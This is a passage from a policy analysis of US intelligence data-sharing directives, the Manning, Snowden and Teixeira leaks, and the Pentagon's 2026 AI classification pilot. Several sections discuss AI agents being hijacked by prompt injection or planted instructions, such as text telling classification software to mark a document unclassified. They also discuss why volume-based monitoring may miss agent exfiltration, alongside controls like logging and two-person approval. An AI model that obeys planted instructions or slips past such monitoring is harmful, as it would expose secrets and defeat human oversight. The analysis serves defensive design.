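There is little public evidence of how well the directive has worked, and most of it comes from the officials responsible. The guidance on disputes requires the boards to record every request and its outcome, and to send ODNI the numbers and timelines each quarter if asked. These figures should exist, but neither they nor an independent evaluation of the directive seem to be public. An official account from about 2010, *Improving Protection While Expanding Access*, says the agencies "continued the transformation of information sharing"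 by implementing the directive, but that description reveals little about results. Even the number of appeals would be hard to interpret, because a low number could mean either that stewards shared freely or that analysts did not appeal because they expected to lose.

The attempted airliner bombing of December 2009 is a partial test of the directive. It came almost seven months after June 1, the deadline for stewards to make finished analysis available through the new system. The official reviews suggest that the agencies had partly met the duty to provide but had done worse at the duty to discover, since officials did not search some databases. It is unclear how much of the analysts' access came from the directive, because the agencies had been connecting their databases for years.

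Later orders suggest that progress was slow. A 2013 memo from the director, quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, told agencies to provide automated discovery and retrieval on a new shared computer system unless they had an exemption. Access would still depend on "content and mission need". The new system was one reason to repeat the instruction, but the director would have had less need to repeat it if all the agencies had obeyed it since 2009.

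ODNI's *Intelligence Community Data Management*, also called Directive 504, addresses many of the same issues as Directive 501. The Federation of American Scientists' *Intelligence Community Directives* dates it to June 2024. It requires agencies to automate the discovery and sharing of data and to enter all their data in a common catalog, with a separate catalog for records that are exempt from discovery. It also requires the intelligence agencies' chief data officer to establish common labels for data, which agencies must apply to older electronic records only "to the extent practicable". Fifteen years after Directive 501, agencies still had to do part of the groundwork for automatic access, and many old records may never be labeled.

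### Whether software can be authorized personnel

An AI agent would be well suited to the duty to discover, but the directive gives that duty to authorized personnel, and the rules seem to be written for humans. Nextgov wrote of "employees", and a requester must have a role and an assigned mission need. The guidance on attributes refers to "personnel or processes", which implies that a running program is not personnel.

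The same guidance does let software have its own access. It defines a "subject" that can move information as "generally an individual, process, or device", and allows a process to have attributes. Directive 504 requires agencies to make data discoverable and accessible for "humans, technology, and analytic capabilities". Together, these rules suggest that an agent may have its own login and attributes but has no mission need of its own, and must rely on that of a person or an office.

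ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), or Directive 505, takes a similar position. It makes intelligence personnel accountable for analysis and decisions that draw on AI, and requires that they be able to reject an AI system's findings. Its definition of AI is broad enough to include agents, though it never mentions them. Avril Haines signed the directive on January 17, 2025, and the Trump administration has since made technical amendments because it had repealed earlier diversity policies.

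Directive 505 requires data access for the agencies' AI to follow the "responsibility to provide" principle of Directive 501, except where a record is exempt from discovery or law and policy forbid access. The presumption in favor of sharing therefore extends to software, but how far is unclear. The requirement could mean that a steward has to treat an AI agent's request like an analyst's, or only that agencies need a good reason to keep data from AI systems.

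Directive 505 also does not apply to AI that a parent department supplies, as long as nobody uses it for intelligence and it does not run on intelligence networks. The directive would probably not cover a DIA employee who writes a travel request on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform.

### Whose need counts

When an agent works for one analyst on one task, that analyst's mission need applies, and the agent should open nothing that the analyst could not. These limits are harder to apply when analysts share an agent. If the missile analyst's agent retrieves the CIA report and keeps notes, it might use the report an hour later to answer a colleague who tracks shipping and asks about the same company. The 2010 guidance allows use only for the mission need of the person who received the report, so the colleague would need a separate justification.

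An agency could avoid this by wiping the agent's memory after each task and giving it only the current user's attributes. But the agent could then no longer connect the two analysts' work, which is a large part of its purpose. The agency could instead treat the whole office's mission as the relevant need. That keeps the connections but comes close to giving everyone in the office access to anything that any one of them is allowed to see.

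A classification rule in Directive 505 gives agencies another reason to keep access narrow. Each agency's chief AI officer must determine whether a system could reveal or recreate classified data it has been exposed to. If it could, its output takes the highest classification and the most restrictive markings of all that data, unless existing guidance supports a different treatment. An agent that had retained data from a tightly held compartment might therefore have to put that compartment's markings on a summary of newspaper articles. The rule would presumably not apply to an agent that retains nothing from the records it reads once a task ends.

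Connecting a model to data is also subject to legal limits. *Interim Guidance on Foundation AI models issued by the Intelligence Community* summarizes rules under which agencies may connect a model to other data and tools without retraining it. If the Attorney General's guidelines cover the data, the purpose and use must comply with them, and data from FISA surveillance is subject to further restrictions. These rules may therefore prevent a steward from sharing a record with an agent, even if the steward is willing.

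### Discovery without retrieval

Directive 501 suggests a level of access between full and minimal for AI agents. An agent could search every agency's catalog and list the records that look relevant, but not open them. A human would then decide which to request. If someone misled the agent through prompt injection, it could leak catalog entries but not the reports behind them. Such an agent might have told a CIA analyst in early 2000 that the NSA had older records on a man called Nawaf, if the catalog listed names.

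That proviso is a serious weakness, because the useful detail is often in the body of a report. A catalog that listed only the main subject of each cable would have hidden the nickname "Mukhtar", which the CIA needed to match across cables in 2001. Adding every name and nickname would fix this but make the catalog more sensitive, and an agent could read all of it. Exempt records would stay hidden in either case.

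The number of requests is also a problem, because the dispute process is built for people who ask for records one at a time. If an agent found 2,000 relevant entries overnight and drafted a request for each, a steward would have ten business days to answer them all, with specific facts to justify every refusal. Stewards must also normally accept a requester's account of mission need, and a language model can write 2,000 plausible accounts in minutes. Requiring the analyst to choose and sign each request would restore some restraint but leave many leads unopened.

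The Sensitive Review Boards offer a different model. Their members are already supposed to look across nearly everything, including exempt records, and alert colleagues to what they are missing. An agent that worked only for a board could read as widely as its members do and report only to them. The members would then decide which analyst should have a record and ask the steward for it. This might give agencies much of the benefit of broad access without showing more secrets to ordinary users. But it would put nearly all of an agency's most sensitive holdings, and many of other agencies', within reach of one computer system. The guidance grants such access to named officials and does not extend it to software.

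Directive 504, Directive 505 and the guidance on disputes, attributes and later use contain no rule on whether an agent may file a request in its own name, or whose need it should cite when it serves several people. They also don't settle whether an agent may search for records that its user is not allowed to open. Directive 505 does order further guidance on using AI to analyze information about Americans. Until ODNI publishes rules for agents, stewards and agency heads decide what an agent may see, using procedures written for people.

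## Manning, Snowden and Teixeira: what wide access cost

Under Directive 501, a steward could weigh a request before releasing a restricted record. But hundreds of thousands of people had accounts on SIPRNet, the Pentagon's secret-level network, and could open many files from other departments without asking anyone. In January 2010, a year after Mike McConnell signed the directive, one account holder began sending classified files to WikiLeaks, a website that publishes leaked documents.

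Of the three leaks often blamed on need to share, only Chelsea Manning's depended mainly on the sharing that followed September 11. Edward Snowden, who leaked in 2013, used his powers as a system administrator. Jack Teixeira, who leaked in 2023, maintained computers in a unit whose supervisors let him keep reading material he didn't need.

### Manning and the diplomatic cables

Manning, then known as Bradley Manning, went to Iraq in October 2009 as an Army intelligence analyst. According to the Army appeals court's opinion in *United States v. Manning*, reprinted by FindLaw, her work included downloading military reports of attacks and other incidents and plotting them on maps. Her job therefore required her to copy some secret records in bulk. Her account also gave her access to 700 assessments of Guantanamo prisoners and to cables from embassies around the world, though it is harder to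 see why she needed them.

The cables were on SIPRNet because of the push for sharing. In 2006, the State Department set up the database that held them, according to The Foreign Service Journal (2011). Design flaws and user confusion also filled the database with cables that nobody had meant to send outside the department.

The Senate Homeland Security Committee's *Information Sharing in the Era of WikiLeaks* (2012), the transcript of a March 2011 hearing, shows how nobody ended up deciding who needed to read the cables. Patrick Kennedy, the State Department's under secretary for management, testified that the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies had asked for the cables and that the Pentagon had paid to put them on its network, SIPRNet. He thought the State Department could not decide which private or lieutenant should read which cable, so the receiving agency had to control access. Thomas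 Ferguson, a senior Pentagon intelligence official, said that the owner of each site on SIPRNet chose who could open it. The State Department therefore left the need-to-know decision to the Pentagon, which left it to site owners, who did not make it for the cables.

Manning copied files onto CDs and carried them to her living quarters. The discs attracted no attention because, she said in an online chat, people in her unit were always bringing in music and films on CD. In late March 2010 she installed Wget, a free program that downloads files in bulk, and used it to take about 250,000 cables.

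"We took a risk," Ferguson told the senators. He said many agencies in the United States had blocked copying to discs and drives for a decade or more. The Pentagon still allowed it in the war zone so that troops could quickly move data between networks, including to allies' systems. By the time of the leak, about 40% of the Pentagon's systems in the continental United States had new monitoring software, but the patchwork of computers in Iraq had none.

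Manning was caught because of an informant, not a security system. She told Adrian Lamo, a hacker she had contacted online, what she had done. He went to the authorities on May 25, about four months after her first upload. A court-martial sentenced her to 35 years in prison, and President Obama commuted the sentence in January 2017.

The Pentagon had taken the risk, but the State Department and the people who talked to its diplomats faced many of the consequences. The department had to set up a group to review the danger to individuals. Kennedy also said that some foreign governments had become less willing to share information with the United States.

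### Snowden and administrator rights

The House Intelligence Committee's *Review of the Unauthorized Disclosures* (2016) is the fullest official account of Snowden's leak, but it is hostile to him. The committee's staff did not interview Snowden, and they learned what his co-workers thought from officials who had read reports of interviews with the co-workers. The Intercept's *Newly Declassified House Intel Report on Snowden Is Rifled With Obvious Falsehoods* (2016) reported that Snowden and other critics deny the review's conclusions. The review's account of how he took the files is more useful than its judgments of his character because it relies largely on NSA records.

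Snowden worked for the contractor Dell as a system administrator at the NSA's center in Hawaii. Administrators often have permissions that ordinary users lack, because they need them to keep computers running. His job included moving large numbers of files between servers. On July 12, 2012, he began downloading files in bulk for himself. He first used Wget, the program Manning had used, and a similar tool to copy internal web pages belonging to the NSA and other intelligence agencies. The NSA made both tools available to administrators.

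He then went beyond what his job required, using his administrator rights to search colleagues' personal network drives and persuading several colleagues to give him their login credentials so that he could reach files he couldn't open from his own account.

The NSA's monitoring raised no alarm over the large transfers, because Snowden's duties as an administrator included making them. Another administrator noticed that Snowden's personal drive was unusually full and asked him why, but Snowden gave an explanation that fitted his work. His computer setup, a type common in Hawaii at the time, also left a gap in the NSA's controls. In the spring of 2013 he became an analyst for another contractor, Booz Allen Hamilton, which gave him access to more documents. His new desk lacked that setup, so he drove back to his old office after hours to copy the documents.

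Snowden flew to Hong Kong in May. Booz Allen reported him to NSA security on June 5, the day the Guardian published its first article based on his documents, about the collection of millions of Americans' phone records. By then he had been taking files for almost eleven months.

The intelligence agencies estimate that Snowden removed about 1.5 million documents. By August 2016, news organizations had published or cited less than 0.1 percent of them. Snowden says he has not given the full collection to anyone, and the agencies do not know how much of it foreign governments have. The committee expected the government to eventually spend billions of dollars limiting the damage.

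Post-2001 sharing accounts for part of what Snowden took. Other agencies had put pages on JWICS, the top-secret network, for colleagues elsewhere to read, and he would have found fewer of them on a narrower network. But the NSA would still have needed administrators even if it had shared nothing, and nobody had decided to share the personal drives he searched.

### Teixeira and his supervisors

Teixeira, an airman in the Massachusetts Air National Guard, maintained computers for the 102nd Intelligence Wing. His job required an account on JWICS but did not require him to read the intelligence there. According to Nextgov's *USAF cracks down on ‘need to know’ violations* (2023), the Air Force inspector general found that people in the unit treated access to a classified system as if it were a need to know, and that many disregarded the rule that they must have a valid reason to look at something.

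Teixeira shared what he found on Discord, a chat platform popular with video gamers. The Washington Times (2023) reported more than 40 images, mostly about the war in Ukraine. He began leaking in 2022, and the government learned of it only in April 2023, after the images had spread to other sites. He pleaded guilty in 2024 and received a 15-year sentence.

Some of Teixeira's supervisors had caught him looking at intelligence unrelated to his work. They told him to stop but did not pass everything they knew to security officials, and he kept his account. The inspector general found that he had acted alone, according to MeriTalk's *Air Force Details Data Access Reforms in Discord Leak Report*, but the Air Force disciplined 15 other people, from sergeants to colonels. MPR News' *The Air National Guard disciplines 15 members* (2023) reports that the Air Force also relieved the commander of his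 wing and gave the work of one of the wing's groups to other units.

The shared top-secret network gave Teixeira more to read. But the argument for need to share was about analysts and investigators, not the people who maintained their computers, as Teixeira did. His supervisors could have stopped him from reading intelligence without withholding any from analysts.

### What the government changed

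The clearest retreat from sharing came in November 2010, when the State Department cut SIPRNet's connection to its cable database, but the retreat was limited. Kennedy (2011) explained in his written testimony for the March 2011 hearing, *Information Sharing in the Era of WikiLeaks*, that the database remained available on JWICS and that the department still sent cables automatically to more than 65 agencies. In the period when it posted 250,000 cables to SIPRNet, the department distributed 2.4 million by other routes. People in the field who had only SIPRNet lost access to the database.

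Kennedy also described a possible replacement, in which users would search for cables and see details such as the subject line but not the text. They would then ask their own agency for the cable. Directive 501 had already set out this split between discovery and retrieval for intelligence. Moving the cables to JWICS, a more secret network, gave limited protection, since Snowden took documents from it and Teixeira had an account on it.

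The Pentagon concentrated on limiting copying, and by March 2011 it had disabled writing to discs and drives on about 88% of SIPRNet machines. The others, mostly in war zones, could still copy data under strict controls, such as a shared kiosk where two people had to take part in any transfer. Ferguson said that troops could still move information as fast as before. The Pentagon also planned to give every SIPRNet user an identity card by the end of 2012, so it could eventually limit each person to the files that suited their role. Senator Susan Collins, who favored such limits, warned that officials might define the roles so narrowly that analysts would again lose access to information they needed.

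In October 2011 President Obama signed Executive Order 13587, which made these efforts government-wide. It required each agency that uses classified networks to appoint a senior official to oversee both sharing and safeguarding, to assess its own compliance, and to run an insider-threat program. These programs look for employees or contractors who may misuse their access, by monitoring their activity on classified networks and combining it with other information, such as personnel and security records. A new task force led by the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence wrote minimum standards for the programs, and the White House issued them in November 2012. The order's policy statement calls for sharing classified information immediately and securely with authorized users around the world, rather than restoring the old need-to-know rule.

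The order made the Defense Secretary and the director of the NSA jointly responsible for technical safeguards on classified networks. Nine months later, Snowden began copying the NSA's files. The House Intelligence Committee concluded that fairly simple measures would have stopped him or greatly reduced what he took. It named automatically detecting tools such as Wget, disabling computer drives for staff who did not need them, and requiring two people to carry out transfers. The Pentagon had applied the last two to SIPRNet by early 2011, but the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, had not done enough to apply them to the networks Snowden used.

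After Snowden's leak, the NSA drew up a list of security improvements, including cutting the number of people with administrator rights, but many were unfinished in July 2014. In August 2016, the Defense Department's inspector general found that the agency had not effectively reduced the number of administrators or fully introduced technology to oversee the remaining ones. By then, Congress had also ordered a two-person rule for the most powerful administrators.

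Teixeira's arrest led Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin to order a 45-day review of security across the department. The review, which ended in mid-2023, found no single point of failure. Austin then told the services to account for their secure rooms and the people using them, to tighten control of top-secret documents, and to set up a joint office to oversee user monitoring.

Apart from the withdrawal of the cables, the main corrections left most sharing between agencies in place. The government made files harder to copy, monitored users more closely, and tried to limit administrators. Directive 501 and the sharing duties in the 2004 reform act remained in force.

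### Carelessness or a matter of time

Michael Hayden, who had led both the NSA and the CIA, accepted that the response to September 11 had created new vulnerabilities. But he told The Cipher Brief that nobody had required the agencies to "increase information sharing and do it stupidly." He thought that sharing more was right but had perhaps needed more care. James Clapper, then Director of National Intelligence, spoke of finding the "sweet spot" between sharing and protecting information. Similarly, Ferguson told the senators that the Pentagon wanted to raise security to match the level of sharing rather than reduce sharing.

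The military lacked ordinary, established controls in the Manning case. Senator Susan Collins said that a 2007 law had already required intelligence agencies to install some means of auditing their systems. She pointed out that her credit card company could spot an unusual charge almost at once, while the military had missed a quarter of a million downloads.

According to the Congressional Research Service, Representative Mike Rogers, who chaired the House Intelligence Committee in 2011, said that "need-to-share got us into trouble with WikiLeaks and with other leaks." He still favored sharing, but with better checks on each user's identity. A stronger version of his complaint is that wide access will eventually lead to a large leak, however careful agencies are.

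A leak becomes more likely as more people get access. The Congressional Research Service put the number of Defense Department users of SIPRNet at between 400,000 and 500,000. Suppose 500,000 people can open a database and each independently has a one-in-a-million chance (an invented figure) of leaking it in any year. The chance that at least one of them leaks it is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^500,000, or about 39%, in one year and more than 99% over ten. With 5,000 people, the ten-year chance is about 5%. Wide access also makes each leak bigger, because each leaker can reach more material.

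The Federation of American Scientists' *Agencies Boost Surveillance of Classified Networks* (2011) points out that more than 99.9% of classified documents do not leak. That is reasonable evidence that the whole system has not failed, but it is less reassuring about a particular database, where one person may take everything.

Better controls can make each person less likely to leak and limit how much anyone can take. Whether they are enough depends on the kind of leak. Manning and Snowden took so much that limits on copying would have made a large difference. Those limits would have done little about Teixeira's 40 or so images, and a spy can memorize an informant's name. Small leaks of very sensitive material therefore justify narrower access, or at least supervisors who act on what they see. For bulk leaks, Hayden's view looks right in principle, but the NSA was still not taking all the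 necessary care three years after the worst leak in its history.

### An AI agent with the same access

The problems of speed and scale are worse with AI agents. Manning had to burn discs and carry them to her quarters, and Snowden had to drive to another building. An agent with a network connection can search a database and send the results elsewhere within minutes. The risk calculation also changes, because it was based on people deciding independently whether to leak. A thousand copies of an agent built on one model may share the same weakness, so an attacker whose planted instruction works on one copy might be able to use it on all of them.

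Insider-threat programs would also have less to look for in an AI agent. They watch for grievances, money trouble and odd behavior at work, and there were warning signs of some kind in all three cases. An agent has no career grievances or debts, but it can still expose secrets by mistake or because an outsider with a motive has misled it. Prosecution could deter only the people who deploy the agent.

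Agencies have two advantages over an AI agent that they lacked over Snowden. They can log every file it opens and every message it sends, provided that it runs only on machines they control. They can also revoke its access in seconds, whereas Booz Allen did not start looking for Snowden until two weeks after he had left the country. But revoking access does not recover anything already sent, and logs help only if someone can tell suspicious activity from normal work. The NSA missed Snowden's transfers because moving files in bulk was his job. Reading thousands of records is an agent's job too, so an alarm based on volume would either go off constantly or have a threshold too high to catch a theft.

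The two-person rule probably carries over best to AI agents. An agent could read widely inside a network while a person approved anything that left the network, as long as there were few enough transfers to check.

Manning's case also bears on what permission an agent inherits. Her defense noted that the government did not dispute her authority to open all the information she allegedly accessed. The appeals court still upheld her conviction for exceeding authorized access to a computer, because of how she collected the cables. She had agreed not to put unauthorized software on the network, but she used Wget to bypass the State Department's portal and take files directly from the server. The judges wrote that the case would have raised a different issue if she had clicked through the portal for each cable. On that reasoning, an analyst's right to read records one at a time does not automatically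 cover a program that gathers them in bulk. Running an agent with its user's full permissions, as a contractor's agent did in 2026, removes that distinction unless someone has approved the agent as well as the user.

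## Overclassification and the Pentagon's 2026 automated classification pilot

Need to know, Directive 501 and the controls that followed the leaks all rely on a record's marking, so they protect a harmless record wrongly marked secret as carefully as a dangerous one. Overclassification means marking information as secret when the rules don't justify it, or as more secret than they justify. In October 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered a trial of AI software meant to reduce overclassification. If the software works, people and AI agents will be able to see more without higher clearances.

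### Why officials mark too much

An official who marks a harmless report secret will probably face no consequences, while one who leaves a dangerous report unmarked may lose a career. The 2009 order allows sanctions for improper classification, but a marking that is too high rarely does visible damage, so usually nothing prompts an investigation. The 9/11 Commission observed that no one had to bear the long-term consequences of overclassifying, which included substantial financial costs. Steven Aftergood, who ran a project on government secrecy at the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), reported in the Center for American Progress' *9/11 Commission Puts Spotlight on Secrecy* that federal spending on protecting classified information rose by $1 billion in 2003, to $7.5 billion.

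The standard is also hard to apply, because two sensible officials can disagree about whether a disclosure would do "serious" or "exceptionally grave" damage. The Army tried to make the choice more methodical in 2006. In a tutorial quoted in *Army Presents Standard Classification Methodology* (Aftergood, 2006), the Army warned that overclassification is costly and slows development, and that underclassification can cause compromise. Aftergood added that classifying correctly still takes informed judgment.

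Some officials have worse motives for overclassifying. In 2004 the Army marked as secret a general's report on the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib, in Iraq, although the rules forbid classifying information to conceal violations of law. But William Leonard, then director of the Information Security Oversight Office, thought improper classification was due to ignorance "more often than not".

Ignorance spreads easily because most markings are copied from earlier decisions. Only a few officials have original classification authority, the power to decide for the first time that something is secret. They record their decisions in security classification guides. Other people with clearances can generally classify only derivatively, by carrying over the marking of a secret source they quote or summarize. Suppose a 2010 guide classifies a radar's range as secret, and the manufacturer prints the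 range in a brochure in 2018. Until someone changes the guide, every new report that mentions the range is secret, and so is any passage in a later report that draws on one of those reports.

Classification guides become outdated, and canceling old ones seems to help. According to FAS's *Secrecy System to Undergo "Thoughtful Scrutiny"*, the first government-wide review of the guides canceled some of them and appears to have contributed to a record low in new original classification decisions in 2014. That figure excludes derivative classification decisions, which are far more numerous.

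The Information Security Oversight Office's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025) describes the latest inspections, which covered nine classification guides from the Commerce Department, the State Department and the Pentagon's research agency DARPA. Eight were deficient. Three gave no specific reasons for classifying information or left too much of the decision to the reader. At one agency the guide met the rules, but none of the employees inspectors interviewed used it or knew it existed. Employees who don't know about their guide have little to go on except the markings on other documents.

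### How much is overclassified

Nobody has reliably measured overclassification. The government has published counts of classification decisions, which fell from a record 15.6 million in fiscal 2004 to 14.2 million in fiscal 2005. But as Aftergood (2006) pointed out, readers could not tell from the official report how many of those decisions were wrong.

The best-known estimates are therefore impressions. The Moynihan Commission, which Congress set up to study government secrecy, quoted in its 1997 report a former National Security Council official's guess that only about 10% of classification protected legitimate secrets. According to OODA Loop, 9/11 Commission chairman Thomas Kean told reporters in July 2004 that half of the classified documents he had reviewed did not need to be classified. Kean had read many documents, but his inquiry had chosen them because they concerned one plot, and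 an outsider can easily miss why a dull detail matters to a spy agency. Leonard, who had spent 30 years in government, said the number of improperly classified cases amazed him but gave no percentage.

Formal challenges give a firmer but narrower number. Government employees can dispute a classification, and they did so hundreds of times in 2017. FAS (2018) reported that 8% of the challenges succeeded. This rate should not be read as the share of all records that are overclassified. Employees presumably challenge the markings that look worst, which should raise the rate, while agencies have some interest in upholding their own decisions, which should lower it. Nearly all the challenges also came from a few agencies.

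The most recent official figure is also easy to misread. In fiscal 2024, inspectors from the Information Security Oversight Office examined 161 classified documents at five agencies and found errors or discrepancies in 34% of them. The most common fault was citing "multiple sources" for a document's classification without listing them. The office gave no separate rate for overclassification. Four of the five agencies mainly read secrets produced by other agencies, so we can learn little from the sample about the biggest producers, such as the CIA and the NSA.

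Still, the inspectors' findings show how copying works. If a document has no source list, a later reader who doubts its marking cannot trace that marking to the decision behind it. One agency had reported creating hundreds of classified documents, most of which turned out to be email replies and forwards.

Overclassified records are not always released as they age. The 9/11 Commission wrote a 7,000-word summary of what presidents had read about al Qaeda in the three years before the attacks. The Commission did not want the summary to stay classified, but in May 2026 the Public Interest Declassification Board's *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar Year 2025* (2026) listed it among records that still were. The board, which advises the president and Congress, wants it released.

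This evidence strongly suggests that overclassification is common, but it only weakly supports any particular percentage. Kean's figure of half is reasonable if it is treated as a rough estimate rather than a measurement.

### Why users ask for access instead of better labels

If half of all classified records are harmless, there is roughly an even chance that a record someone is refused contains nothing sensitive. They cannot check without opening it, but they can judge from the secret records they have already read, many of which were dull. After enough refusals, they can reasonably guess that the steward is being obstructive.

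The user can then ask for access or try to get the label changed. To change the label, the user has to persuade the official who made the original decision or file a challenge that will probably fail. Even a successful challenge mostly benefits other people, because one employee does the work and every later reader gets the record. A request for access needs only one approval and solves the user's immediate problem. So users ask for access, the label stays wrong, and the next person has to ask again.

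This also weakens the steward's position when the danger is real. Directive 501 requires a steward to justify a refusal with specific facts. There are none for a harmless record, so the steward has to share it. A steward who has had to drop many objections will find it harder to persuade anyone that the next record could get an informant killed.

Government Executive's *Some secret military programs are getting a little less secret* (2024) describes a 2021 pilot that gave contractors more access to special access programs. John Plumb, then the Pentagon's head of space policy, worried that overclassification was hampering people's work and wanted stricter criteria for creating such programs. Leaks had made reform harder, because each one brought calls to tighten access.

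A month before Feinberg's memo, the Department of War (2026) announced about 50 mobile secure rooms equipped with computer systems so that more companies could do classified work. Companies need such rooms to work on real secrets, so the announcement doesn't prove that records are overclassified. But every harmless record that keeps too high a marking adds to the demand for secure rooms.

### Feinberg's memo

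Feinberg signed the memo on October 5, 2026, and Lawrence (2026) reported its contents two days later in *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*. The department has six months, until early April 2027, to begin an "initial small-scale deployment" of the Automated Classification Management Environment (ACME), a set of AI-aided tools from the Air Force. The Air Force's top civilian official will run the trial for the whole department.

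If the trial succeeds, ACME is to become "the single, digital authoritative reference" for all of the Pentagon's original classification decisions. This could mean a searchable catalog of decisions that officials have made, replacing hundreds of separate guides. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyzes satellite imagery, already has a similar consolidated guide that its staff can search through an online portal. The phrase could also describe a more ambitious system that makes the decisions itself. The 2009 order reserves original classification for designated officials, so such a system would presumably need a new order.

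Feinberg argued that outdated procedures lead to incorrect classifications, which slow innovation by "trapping vital data in stovepipes", or separate systems that do not share data. He also wrote that the procedures delay the release of information and erode public trust. The events before September 11 support part of his case, because the NSA's blanket caveat on its bin Laden reports was a marking error of the kind ACME might catch. Other stovepipes had nothing to do with markings, and better labels would not have helped with the databases that officials did not search before the Christmas 2009 airliner plot.

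An Air Force notice published in August described hundreds of officials with original classification authority who worked with archaic programs and produced outdated guidance, high error rates and frequent overclassification. It also reported a paper backlog of roughly 140 million pages. At one minute a page, reading the backlog would take about 2.3 million hours, or a year of full-time work for more than 1,100 people. Software could read the pages faster, but someone would have to scan them first.

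The same notice raises doubt about how ready ACME is. Feinberg's memo treats it as a system the Air Force has created, but IC News' *Air Force posts ACME RFI* shows that on August 28, less than six weeks before the memo, the Air Force was still asking companies whether they could supply the technology. It gave them a week to answer and welcomed firms from outside the defense industry. The system was supposed to handle every stage of classification under the 2009 order, from the first decision to declassification, and to support the military's project to connect sensors and commanders across the services. Perhaps the Air Force had a working core and wanted companies to extend it.

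The idea of automated marking predates the Pentagon's pilot. *Transforming the Security Classification System*, from the declassification board, outlined a tool that would compare a new record with existing ones and suggest a marking. If the record's author disagreed, the record would go to security staff and original classifiers, and the tool would learn from their ruling. The Air Force hired Polysentry to build software for sorting and marking documents, according to The Defense Post's *Polysentry Receives US Air Force AI Data Management Contract* (2023). The Navy has looked at generative AI for the same purpose. In Federal News Network's *Navy explores generative AI to automate security classification*, one speaker compares what people ask for to "a little clippy", after the cartoon paperclip that once offered help in Microsoft Office.

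The ACME trial has moved forward since October. Federal News Network's *DoD rolls out new system to improve classified information handling* (2026) reported on November 24 that the department was introducing ACME to cope with its growing volume of classified material. No accuracy figures seem to be public, and the Pentagon did not immediately answer when DefenseScoop asked which AI models the trial would use.

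### Wallin's objections and the human error rate

Josh Wallin, who studies AI at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told DefenseScoop that Feinberg was right about overclassification and stovepipes. He said automation could help with records that people mark too high, too low or otherwise wrongly. He also thought most of the information was probably not sensitive enough for a mistake to matter much.

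Wallin worried mainly that AI might make mistakes faster than people do, and that a sensitive record could be marked too low and released without anyone noticing. He also worried that faster sharing would send more records to allies whose security may be weak, and that an adversary could piece together a secret from several releases that were each harmless on their own. He questioned the short timetable as well.

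People already make many mistakes, but the best official figure, 34%, consists largely of missing paperwork and cannot serve as the error rate that software has to beat. Marking a record too low also does more damage than marking it too high. An official can lower a marking that is too high at any time, and the harm in the meantime is delay. If a marking is too low, people without the right clearance may read or copy the record, and raising the marking later does not undo that. Software that made half as many mistakes as people could still be worse if more of its mistakes were markings that were too low.

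*Artificial Intelligence for Derivative Security Classification*, a September 2025 report by Gelbard and Hamilton from MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, describes software trained to guess the original markings of declassified government documents. The best model gave just under 30% of the top-secret documents a lower marking. Its overall score, which balances finding the documents at each level against false alarms, was 0.75 out of 1. The training set was small, and poor scans had garbled some of the text. The model was DeBERTa, a small language model far weaker than the frontier models now on classified networks, so the result is a poor guide to what ACME could do in 2026.

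A more lasting problem is deciding which markings are correct. Gelbard and Hamilton warned that the human markings they used were uncertain. If officials have overmarked half of their records, a model that learns to match those markings perfectly will have learned to overclassify. Gelbard and Hamilton suggested having the software apply the official guides instead. This is more promising, and the Air Force's notice also mentions guides, but eight of the nine guides that inspectors examined in fiscal 2024 had defects. Software that follows a bad guide will make the same mistake on every record the guide covers, while a person who ignores the guide will at least make mistakes that vary from day to day.

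A single reference does make such mistakes easier to fix. If the radar's range is no longer secret, an official can change one entry, and the software can find and re-mark every document that relied on it. Today someone would have to find those documents by hand, often without source lists.

Automation would leave much of the incentive to overclassify in place. An official nervous about leaving a report unclassified could cite the software's recommendation, which might encourage lower markings. But someone must also set the confidence threshold at which the software recommends a lower marking. Like the officials who mark records now, that person will be blamed for a leak and get little credit for the millions of records shared more freely. A fair trial would therefore report markings that were too high separately from those that were too low, and have several experts mark a sample without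 seeing the software's answers.

### Relabeling, wider access and AI agents

President Obama's 2009 memo on classification called overclassification a problem, but FAS complained that the memo did not address what role need-to-know restrictions should play on computer networks. The two issues are hard to separate for AI agents, because the label on a record often determines whether an agent can open it.

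Suppose an office holds 1,000 secret records, of which 500 are harmless, and wants an agent to use them. If the agent can see everything, an attacker who takes control of it with a planted instruction can reach 500 real secrets. If the office instead moves the harmless records to a lower level but mistakenly moves 2% of the real secrets too, an agent working at that level can see 510 records, including ten real secrets. The comparison depends heavily on the error rate. If the office mislabeled real secrets as often as the 2025 model missed top-secret documents, the agent could reach nearly 150 of them.

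The ten mislabeled secrets would also have less protection than the 500 had before. More people and agents can open records at the lower level, and nobody would monitor these ten because nobody would know they were sensitive. An agent with wide access at least works on a network where everyone knows the records may be secret.

Relabeling cannot replace access when a useful record needs to stay secret. The NSA's reports on Hazmi came from intercepted messages, and most would probably have stayed classified even if labeled accurately. Someone at the CIA or the FBI still needed to read them. The strongest case for relabeling first is that it leaves fewer classified records, so stewards can spend their time on requests for ones like these.

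CBS News' *Pentagon proposes new secrecy power to withhold unclassified records from public-access laws* (2026) describes a proposal to let the defense secretary withhold "controlled unclassified information", which is not classified but still needs protection. A record could therefore lose its secret marking and become available to AI agents on the Pentagon's unclassified systems but still be withheld from the public.

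As access becomes more automatic, labeling mistakes will matter more. *How the Air Force Is Making AI Safe for the Battlefield* (Collins, 2026) reports that the Air Force's AI strategy prioritizes automated multi-level security, in which one system holds records at several levels and shows each user only the records that user may see. Such a system relies on accurate labels. If ACME marks a record too low, every agent cleared for that level can open it immediately, with no steward to notice the mistake.

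ACME also has to read records at every classification level to mark them, so a remedy meant to spare the Pentagon from opening its files to AI still requires opening them to one AI system. An attacker could plant text in a document instructing the software to mark it unclassified. The central reference would be a target too, because a foreign spy could use a full list of what the Pentagon considers secret, and why, to work out where to look.

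Developers can limit this by doing some of the early work without secrets. The National Archives' *PIDB Public Presentation* (2024) describes a project to turn declassification guides into software, which developers carried out at the unclassified level. The Pentagon could also run a separate copy of ACME on each network, let it suggest labels but not send records anywhere, and require a person to approve any lower marking. Requiring that approval would be slow for 140 million pages. A workable compromise might be to let the software lower markings by itself only where an official has already declared the information harmless, as with the radar in the brochure, and to send uncertain cases to people.

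## Secrets made by combining records: classification by compilation

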